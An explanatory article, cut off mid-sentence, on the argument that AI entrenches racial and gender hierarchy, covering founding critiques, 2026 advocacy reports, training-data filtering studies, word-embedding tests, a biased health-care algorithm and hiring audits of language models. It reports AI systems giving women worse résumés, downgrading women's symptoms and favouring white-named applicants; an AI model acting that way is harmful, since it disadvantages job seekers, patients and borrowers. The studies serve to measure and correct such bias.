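# The concern that powerful AI would entrench white and male dominance

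## What the concern claims and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people usually associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, ranking job applicants or writing a letter. Developers make most AI today by training, which means feeding a program a huge number of examples and adjusting it until it can predict or imitate them. The examples are records of human life (text, photographs, court files, hiring decisions), and human life has been unequal. Since the 2010s, scholars of race, gender and technology have argued that AI trained on these records will carry old inequalities forward, and that those inequalities will become harder to undo because a small and mostly privileged group controls the technology.

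In its strongest form, the concern is that powerful AI would entrench "white patriarchal dominance", meaning social arrangements that give white people and men more power, income and authority than others. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, a study of hiring software, quotes the scholar Jason Edward Lewis, who comes close to this view when he calls bias in AI a feature of knowledge systems "designed over centuries to benefit white men first and foremost". Many campaigners put the concern more mildly, and some write only about gender.

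### The argument in six premises

The argument is scattered over many books and reports. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Societies rank people by race and gender.
2. Developers build AI from the records of those societies, and most developers belong to the advantaged groups.
3. AI therefore reproduces the hierarchy in what it writes, scores and recommends.
4. Its outputs feed back into society. They affect who gets a job, a loan or a police visit, and so they change the records from which later systems learn.
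5. The people who could correct this gain from leaving it alone.
6. Sufficiently powerful AI would close the routes by which people have overturned hierarchies before, such as votes, lawsuits, strikes, revolts and slow changes of mind.

Most of the technical dispute is about the "therefore" in the third line. Unequal records make biased outputs likely, but developers can filter the data, reduce the bias with further training, or withdraw a system if testing reveals bias. So the premise is an empirical claim that could hold for one model but not its successor.

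Feedback and failed correction also depend on each other. A loop that amplifies bias is dangerous mainly when nobody interrupts it, and an uncorrected bias won't necessarily grow without such a loop. The claim that the powerful gain from inaction can hold without malice, as long as fixing a fault costs money and the people it hurts are not the company's most important customers.

### Three strengths of the claim

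People who state the concern often slide between three different conclusions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that AI reproduces domination, which requires only the first three premises. A researcher can test it with a paired audit, which submits applications that are identical except for a sign of race or gender, such as the name, or by comparing outcomes for different groups under a system already in use. A model that marked down white men would be biased, but it would not be reproducing white male dominance, so that result would count against the claim for that model and that task.

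A stronger conclusion is that AI entrenches domination, meaning that it makes an existing inequality more durable or harder to challenge, though not necessarily permanent. Finding bias in a model is not enough to establish this, because the model must be compared with whatever it replaced. If a mildly biased program replaces a heavily biased manager and leaves a log that a court can inspect, discrimination might become easier to fight. Showing entrenchment requires evidence that gaps widen or persist over time, that the people harmed cannot find out or contest what happened, or that known faults go unrepaired.

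The strongest claim is that AI would cause lock-in, a state in which some values or power relations have become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Measurements of present systems could not establish this. Its defenders need to argue that AI would block enough of the ways hierarchies have changed in the past, all at once, and that whoever benefited could keep them blocked for generations. This is hard to show because many hierarchies that looked permanent have fallen. One can accept the earlier claims, including entrenchment, and still reject lock-in, as much of the literature seems to do.

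### How a model picks up a hierarchy

Much of the recent debate is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet.

An invented example shows why this stage picks up social patterns. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" always come before "she" or "he" in the training text, and "she" follows nine times in ten. Training reduces the model's average error. If the model gives "she" the probability p, that error is −(0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.9, so the model learns to match the training text. Critics dislike the word "glitch" for this because nothing has malfunctioned.

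Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, often by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. It can make the model equally likely to treat the nurse as a man or a woman, or teach it to ask which is meant. It can also introduce the preferences of the raters or of the company that instructs them. So nobody can infer how a finished chatbot will behave from its pretraining text alone.

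American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a program lowers an application's score because the applicant has a woman's name. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. A program that rejects anyone with a three-year gap in employment doesn't use gender as a factor, but it will reject more mothers than fathers, so whether it has a disparate impact in the legal sense depends on whether the employer can justify the rule. Deleting names from applications helps prevent disparate treatment but does very little to prevent disparate impact.

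Discrimination can also depend on race and gender together, an idea the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named intersectionality. *Race and Gender* (Gebru, 2019) retells her standard example. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women. She lost because the judges reasoned that the company hired both Black people and women. But the company hired women as secretaries, a job it would not give to Black people, and considered only men for the factory floor, so Black women were shut out of both. Testing an AI system for racial bias and gender bias separately can likewise miss bias against Black women.

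### The founding texts

Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) began with web search, some years before chatbots. Noble had typed "black girls" into Google and gotten pornography. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) also cites the book's findings that results for "Latinas" were mostly pornographic and that image searches for "doctor" or "scientist" returned White men. Noble argues that such results follow from an advertising company ranking the world's information by what makes money. Cave and Dihal also report from Noble that years of criticism eventually led search engines to adjust their results for professions.

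In *Race After Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) shifts attention from individual wrongdoers to automation, arguing that it can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral, or even kind compared with the racism of an earlier era. Benjamin calls this the "New Jim Code", after Jim Crow, the system of laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. The hiding is especially important because people cannot easily challenge discrimination they cannot see, which makes this an argument that automation can entrench discrimination as well as reproduce it. Benjamin opens the book with a childhood memory of police helicopters flying so low over Los Angeles that the roof shook, then observes that data systems now watch people without making a sound.

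Two of Benjamin's anecdotes, which Cave and Dihal repeat, show how correction might fail inside a company. When a member of the team that taught Apple's assistant Siri to recognise different kinds of English asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market. In the other story, a Black computer scientist gave an app a White voice so as not to "create friction". Neither decision required hostility to anyone. These anecdotes cannot show how often companies put commercial reasons first.

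Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, gave the clearest account of the loop. In this example, a company trains a hiring model on its own past data. The model learns that people from marginalised groups (those with less power in society) tend not to succeed there, which may be true, because the workplace is hostile to them. It then selects the kind of people the company already favours. They do well in an environment that suits them, and their success becomes new training data. Gebru adds that a belief in scientific objectivity protects the result from scrutiny, as it once protected Victorian claims about race and the female brain. Gebru's chapter calls for standards on where such systems may operate and for developers from more varied backgrounds, proposals that assume the problem can still be corrected. Two years later, Gebru, Emily Bender and others extended the critique to language models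 in the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots".

By the early 2020s, policy reports were discussing this loop. Ulnicane (2024) examined four high-profile reports on intersectionality in AI and found that they described a vicious cycle in which a largely homogeneous group of white male developers and founders build their own biases into their tools. Ulnicane worried that such reports would be pigeonholed as "women and minorities" issues and leave the main AI agenda unchanged.

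### What the idea of intelligence has been used for

A different line of criticism starts from the concept of intelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) examines how people have used the concept rather than what intelligence is. He argues that they have repeatedly used it to justify some people ruling over others.

Aristotle argued that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to be ruled, and that reason marks the difference. On that basis he placed free men above slaves, men above women, and humans above animals. The idea then lost influence for most of two thousand years, because Christian Europe valued piety and its kings based their right to rule on God or inheritance. It returned in the seventeenth century because republicans wanted an aristocracy of talent to replace hereditary rule, and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest.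 Colonial powers could present taking land as a duty by claiming that colonised peoples were mentally inferior and therefore unfit to govern themselves.

Researchers then looked for numerical evidence. Craniometry, the measuring of skulls, failed to provide it. Francis Galton, who published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and later coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed special help, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way to rank people. Lewis Terman revised it in 1916, and the group tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. In 1923 Carl Brigham, who also created the SAT, the American college entrance test, used the army data to rank "races" by intelligence. He later admitted that the analysis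 was baseless, but by then it had helped to bring in much stricter immigration laws.

Cave draws five links from this history to present debates about AI. The first is an inflated view of intelligence. Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in 2014 that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, a claim that Cave thinks people in most earlier centuries would have found plainly false. The second is about who enters the field. Cave cites research in which academic disciplines that prize "brilliance", including computer science, had fewer women and fewer African Americans, and a 2010 study in which managers in workplaces that called themselves meritocratic favoured men over women who performed equally well. The third is the association of intelligence with mastery of nature, which encourages people to expect AI to solve climate change for them. The fourth is a skewed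 worry about jobs, which focuses on lawyers and other professionals although Cave thinks people who are already marginalised are more likely to suffer. The fifth is the fear that superintelligent machines will dominate humanity, which Cave finds natural in a culture that has long treated superior intellect as a justification for ruling others. Cave quotes Kate Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest voices on this danger are affluent white men.

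The history is well documented, but the links from it to AI are weaker, and Cave offers several of them as hypotheses. Only the link about recruitment into the field is supported by direct measurements. Explaining why people hold a fear also leaves open whether the fear is correct. The field's name can't have much effect, because a hiring model trained on the same records would produce the same scores if the founders had called the field "applied statistics". The pattern of the IQ test does carry over to AI. The test made an existing ranking look like a neutral measurement, which made the ranking harder to argue with.

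### The Whiteness of AI

Cave and Kanta Dihal then searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their own histories would not affect the results. The human-like figures and hands in the images were mostly white in colour, or White in their features, or both. Cave and Dihal found the same in robots, in voice assistants and in films from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*. One study they cite provides some experimental evidence that people see race in machines. Participants looked at photographs of a robot in different skin tones, and between 53 and 70 per cent assigned it the matching race, while 7 to 20 per cent said that race did not apply.

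Cave and Dihal consider three explanations. The first is that White designers may treat Whiteness as the default for "human". They think this is true but insufficient, because the film industry has also portrayed aliens as East Asian tyrants and Caribbean buffoons. They add that Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so people imagine intelligent machines as White too. Their third and most speculative explanation is that White robot servants let people imagine a life of leisure in which the women of colour who now do domestic work are absent.

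Cave and Dihal expect three harms. The images may strengthen the prejudice behind them, influencing who applies for technical jobs and whom managers hire, and so help keep the workforce homogeneous. People may defer even more readily to a machine's judgement when the machine seems White and the person it is judging is not. And public debate may concentrate on risks to White professionals. Cave and Dihal reasonably say that all of this needs further investigation. Two image searches are weak evidence, a robot's white plastic may not represent race, and nobody in this exchange has measured how much stock photographs contribute to biased products.

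Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects the framing altogether, arguing that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. This counters the claim that AI is white by nature, but not the premise about records, because a model's mathematics is neutral only until someone supplies the training data. Within the field, Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) asks for a closer look at how gender and other variables interact with whiteness. Cave and Dihal's reply to Park, *Race and AI*, grants that portrayals of AI vary, but holds that White humans and White-seeming machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a narrow set of stereotypes.

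### How campaigners put it in 2026

The current version is more practical and has less to say about films. A good example is the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), published in October, which concentrates on the United States and on gender. The institute describes four mechanisms: AI systems learn from an unequal past, encode stereotypes, make bias harder to detect by presenting their output as objective, and amplify bias when their output becomes training data for the next model. It follows these through six domains, from jobs and credit to sexual deepfakes. In one example, a large American online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified. The lender profited from the overcharge, so this case shows somebody gaining from inaction more clearly than anecdotes about voice assistants do. In another, GPT-4, a model from 2023,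 ranked diagnoses for a patient whose breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, and it placed panic or anxiety higher when the patient was a woman.

The Gender Equity Policy Institute is claiming entrenchment, in the sense used above. It calls the bias structural and the companies largely unaccountable, but it plans a further report on regulation to make the harms "measurable, auditable, contestable, and enforceable", which suggests it thinks the future is still open.

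UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, takes a similar position. In a June 2026 statement, *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, it calls biased output predictable, given decades of unequal representation, and warns that inequality may be "baked in" to future systems. It reports that 24 of the 138 countries assessed mentioned gender in a national AI strategy and 18 had substantive measures. Women make up 30 per cent of the AI workforce. Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads the agency's work on digital technologies, told Carmo (2026), in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, that the bias is "a choice that we make over and over". An earlier UN Women explainer, *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*, warned of profound inequality "for years to come", which is a weaker claim than that the inequality would be permanent.

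UN Women says that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias and 26 per cent showed both gender and racial bias. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) traces the 44 per cent figure to a centre at the Berkeley Haas business school. The 133 systems appear to come from a collection, dating from about 2021, of systems that people had already reported as biased. If so, 44 per cent is the share of those reported systems whose bias involved gender, not the share of AI systems in general that show gender bias. UN Women also reports that about a fifth of language models' completions of sentences about men or women were sexist or misogynistic. It doesn't name the models or say when they were tested, which matters because models change quickly.

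One part of the UN statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. UN Women tells companies that fairness is profitable, citing research by an advertising alliance it convenes, in which advertisements free of gender stereotypes raised long-term sales by about 16 per cent. If the same is true of AI products, the people able to correct the bias would lose money by leaving it alone. Bias is probably profitable in some cases and unprofitable in others. A lender can profit from overcharging women, while an advertiser can lose sales by insulting them, so the incentive has to be checked case by case.

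Others have widened the argument beyond biased data. In *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, Seo and Chung point to unpaid care, which leaves women less time to retrain or learn to use AI. They too expect a self-reinforcing cycle, though only "without deliberate intervention". In *AI's Anti-Woman Problem* (September 2026), Kim urged policymakers who were getting serious about AI safety not to neglect bias against women.

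### Whose dominance?

"White patriarchal dominance" is a contested description, and it fits some countries better than others. American scholars, writing mostly about American institutions, did much to set the terms of this debate. Gebru allows for differences between countries by referring to the dominance of whichever race or ethnicity is most powerful in a given place, such as White people in the United States and ethnic Han in China. The "patriarchal" part of the phrase fits more countries than the "white" part.

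Racism takes different forms even within the West. Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that in Europe it is usually cultural, directed especially at Muslim immigrants and triggered by signs such as the hijab. Schelenz worked with Afghan refugee women in Germany on a phone app to help them settle. Their obstacles included software in English and the Latin alphabet, and designs that ignored religious norms about sharing photographs or talking to unrelated men. An audit that varied only race and gender would have missed most of these obstacles. Schelenz cites one scholar's list of fourteen systems that structure social difference, including religion and wealth. American Black feminism produced the idea of intersectionality and inspired much of this criticism of AI, but Schelenz thinks it has paid too little attention to religion, wealth and language.

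Schelenz still thinks the analysis can apply in other countries, because each system similarly sets up a norm and treats everyone else as a deviation from it. On that reading, being white is one example of such a norm. If Gebru is right, a hiring model trained in Shanghai on Chinese records would tend to favour Han men, and all six premises could be applied to it without mentioning white people.

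## How social inequality enters training data and prediction targets

Inequality can enter an AI system at two points before anyone uses it. The text and images a developer collects may come mostly from some groups or describe others badly. The developer may also train the system to predict a quantity that unequal treatment has distorted, such as how much a health system spends on a patient. More varied text would not fix a badly chosen prediction target, so the two problems need different evidence and different solutions.

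### From writer to model

The best-known account of the data problem is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Bender and colleagues follow text from the person who writes it to the model that learns from it, and argue that at each of four steps some people's words are more likely to drop out. Even a collection as large as Common Crawl, a public archive of petabytes of web pages, may therefore not represent humanity well.

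Young people and people in rich countries have more access to the internet, so they write more of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, between 8.8 and 15 per cent were women or girls. These figures describe particular sites around a decade ago, so they don't show what a current model learned from.

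Harassment then drives some writers away. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter that documented several cases in which people who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, skew the data further because they find pages by following links. They are less likely to reach blogs that few other sites link to, such as those where older people in Britain and America discuss age discrimination.

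Finally, developers delete much of what the crawler collects as junk. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep pages resembling the ones Reddit users had linked to. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) leaves out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. One is "twink", slang for a slim young gay man, so the list removes pages that gay people wrote for each other along with the pornography.

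These losses multiply, so a group can end up underrepresented even if no single loss is large. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and at each of the four steps its text survives at 80 per cent of the rate of everyone else's. The ratio of its text to everyone else's is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and its share of the final collection is 0.41/1.41, or 29 per cent.

Bender and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. Their evidence for this is weaker because it concerns who contributes to the data, not which opinions they express. Most young men on Reddit are not white supremacists, and the list used to filter C4 removes pages containing "white power" and some racial slurs.

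### What measurements of the collections found

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. The researchers used software to estimate which group's English each document most resembled, and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely match.

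It was the most likely answer for 0.007 per cent of documents in the RedPajama corpus and 0.18 per cent in RedPajama-v2, whose makers filtered relatively little. The share was 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text.

C4 gives the clearest evidence about filtering, because Deas and colleagues could count its documents with and without the 400-word list. The list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but about 37 per cent of those in African American Language. Some of this removal was intended, since annotators judged the unfiltered texts to be offensive or stereotyped more often. Many newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were still more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of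 good text, which is surprising given the worry about who writes it.

The exact shares are uncertain. Three annotators, all native speakers, found recognisable features of African American Language in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share may therefore be lower, although software built on Twitter posts may also miss genuine examples. It is also unclear what share would be fair. The Black share of the American population is a poor benchmark, because people often write differently online from how they speak at home. Nobody outside the companies can run this count on the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o.

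The quality of the text is a separate problem. About 12 per cent of the C4 documents that the software picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which annotators found features of African American Language, they thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating Black speech to sell things. Adding more text like this would not help much. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, which suggests that a model should understand the dialect but needn't write in it.

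Filters also flag mentions of some groups more often than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list caught 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs slightly reversed the pattern, flagging 3.5 per cent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people, because it has no vocabulary about transgender people.

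Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the error rate for the web as a whole. Their group comparisons cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to delete an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. But they support the "twink" example that Bender and colleagues gave in 2021 without any measurements.

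### How word counts become associations

Word embeddings, an older and simpler technology, help explain how a model comes to associate men with careers. A word embedding is a list of about 300 numbers that represents a word. Software sets the numbers according to which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar settings get similar lists. If "John" appears near "salary" more often than "Amy" does, the numbers for "John" will tend to be closer to those for "salary".

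*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduces the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures human biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can, and in which faster sorting suggests a stronger mental link. The new test replaces speed with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

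The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, men's and women's names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career words and family words). The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

and the size of the bias is

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y.

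Here is an invented example with four names.

| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Joan | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The men's names average 0.15 and the women's −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.135, so d is about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether this could be luck, the test splits the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger. Four names allow only six such splits. The real split gives the largest difference, but that would happen by chance one time in six, so a serious test needs more names.

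Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on embeddings made from 840 billion words and word-like units of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to career words as opposed to family words (1.81). They also tested names from a paired audit in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more invitations to interview. The effect size for these names was 1.50. Although the embedding was not choosing candidates, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues treated closeness to pleasant words as the equivalent of an invitation.

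The effect sizes may be too high, since *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a later proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The draft also argued that any AI able to learn from language would inevitably pick up human prejudices. The 2017 published version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped "necessarily" from the title. That seems right, because showing that standard embeddings contain these associations doesn't establish that every possible model must.

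Models also vary in how closely they follow their data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million figures in a huge collection of captioned web images. They then examined two kinds of model trained on it, CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. Counts of how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. Some of the associations in the data were unfavourable to men, who were linked with crime more than expected, as were people whom the software labelled Black or Middle Eastern.

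*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a language model for medical notes and found 32 statistically significant associations between a racial group and a descriptive word. Of these, 21 contradicted the hospital records used in training, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. This may be because ClinicalBERT starts from a general language model that had already learned from other text. Whatever the cause, cleaning the hospital records alone might not have fixed the model.

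### An online world where women are younger

Records can also misrepresent the society that produced them. This is often hard to show, because there is no agreed measure of traits such as a group's competence. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) avoided this problem in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* by studying age. The United States census shows no systematic age gap between men and women in the workforce, so any consistent gap online needs another explanation.

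Researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, covering 3,495 social categories such as "doctor" and "banker". Women looked younger than men in every image collection. Among celebrities whose true ages were known, the women were 6.5 years younger on IMDb, a film database, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps may accurately reflect whom the entertainment business hires and photographs. Occupations are a better test of distortion because the images can be compared with census data. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet the men looked older in Google's images. Text had the same slant. In the language model GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

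Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the pictures affect people's beliefs. They had 459 Americans search Google Images, some for occupations and others, the control group, for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, and asked them all to guess the average age of people in various jobs. Participants who picked a picture of a woman for a job guessed 1.75 years younger than the control group, and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years older. Participants chose their own pictures, so some of this difference could reflect what they already believed. However, the guessed age gap between "female" and "male" jobs was also wider among people who had seen pictures than among controls who thought of a job as mostly female or mostly male.

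In the last experiment, in June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the résumés with women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience than those with men's names. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, more for men than for women, and older men received the highest scores.

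Young women, though, scored higher than young men. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that a preference for young women and older men could still favour men overall, by bringing women into junior jobs and keeping men in senior ones. That is plausible, but they did not follow anyone's career. The experiment does show how a false association can disadvantage women, since a woman who asked for a draft résumé would tend to get one that listed less experience.

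### When the target is a proxy

Even complete and accurate records can lead to discrimination if the developer trains a system to predict the wrong thing. Many systems have to predict something hard to measure, such as need, talent or danger, so developers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. The standard example is a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

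The extra care, which included dedicated nurses and additional appointments, was meant to help people with complex medical needs. Without using race, the program predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, while doctors considered those above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, including the program's scores and the patients' later health. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic admission, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than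 White patients with the same score.

Both results can hold because health systems spent on average $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still made it harder to take time off work or get to a clinic, and that patients' distrust and doctors' prejudice may have contributed. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

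An invented example shows why better prediction wouldn't help. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A program that predicted cost perfectly would give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. If the system assigns nurses by score, a Black patient has to be sicker than a White patient to get one. Among patients with the same score, average cost can be equal for both groups while average illness is higher for Black patients.

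To test the effect of the prediction target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The program that predicted illness was modestly worse at finding high-cost patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those picked by the program that predicted cost.

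In a simulation, the study's researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original program's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That raised the Black share of automatic admissions from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent figure often gets more attention than the 26.7 per cent figure, but the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient really was, so the lower figure is better evidence of what a working program could achieve. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if enrolment had been random among people with similar scores.

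The developer's choice to predict cost was understandable. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, sick people do tend to cost more, and the programme aimed partly to save money. A professional review of the ten most widely used programs also judged accuracy by cost. This makes the case more worrying in one way, because this outcome could arise without anyone wanting it and the usual accuracy check would not have revealed it. It is also encouraging that changing the target removed much of the problem without new data.

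The same problem occurs outside health. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that a person's number of previous offences partly reflects where police have looked for crime, and that a disabled person may struggle to repay a loan because employers discriminate. The records may be accurate in both cases, but using them to judge character will penalise people for how others have treated them.

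### The objection that a model is merely accurate

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still argue that a model which reflects real statistics is merely accurate. A model that linked plumbing equally with both sexes would be a worse guide to who works as a plumber. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found evidence that word associations do reflect real statistics. Across 50 occupation words, the strength of each word's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that job, according to American labour statistics.

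The reply doesn't cover false associations, such as associating men with greater age in industries where the women are older. For true associations, a lot depends on how someone uses the model. A labour economist studying which jobs employ few women needs the real figures, and a model that hid them would make inequality harder to study. But an employer choosing between two plumbers needs to know who will do the job better, and can't learn that from the share of women in the trade.

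Group averages sometimes do carry information about individuals, particularly when an employer or lender knows little else, and ignoring a real average can make predictions less accurate. But using the average disadvantages people who differ from it. If past discrimination produced the average, that discrimination also harms them a second time. Whether this is acceptable is a moral and legal question that a more accurate model can't settle. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as harmful bias that is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". On that definition, inspecting the statistics inside a model can never be enough to identify prejudice.

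A finance department could use the health care program's scores to plan next year's budget, because they forecast spending reasonably well for both Black and white patients. But when a hospital uses the same scores to decide who gets a nurse, it passes over sick Black patients because health systems spent less on similar patients in the past.

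## How language models judge candidates of different race and gender

A language model's biased associations matter most when someone uses the model to choose between people. Hiring is a good test case because economists have measured discrimination by human employers for decades. Researchers can run the same tests on language models to check whether the models favour the people whom employers have traditionally favoured.

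### The human baseline

The main tool is the paired audit. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues later borrowed its names to test word embeddings. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names much more common among babies of one race, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black babies but which many people did not recognise as Black names. They then assigned the remaining names to résumés at random and answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Because the names were assigned at random, a difference in callbacks could only come from the names.

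Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. A white name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white applicants, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black applicants. Most employers treated the two groups equally, usually because they called nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured white applicants and 46 favoured Black applicants.

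Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies. The companies contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no average gender gap, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. So a language model that favours men or women by two points has a gender bias that large American employers, on average, do not.

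These experiments have known weaknesses. A callback isn't a job offer, some employers may not notice a name, and names can suggest social class as well as race. Audits of language models have most of the same problems.

### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told large language models (LLMs) to act as hiring managers. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same gender, age, education and work history, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to arrange a phone interview.

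The oldest model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white candidate, and in 443 it accepted only the Black candidate. It treated both candidates alike in the other 22,628 pairs, which therefore cancel out. The gap in favour of white names is

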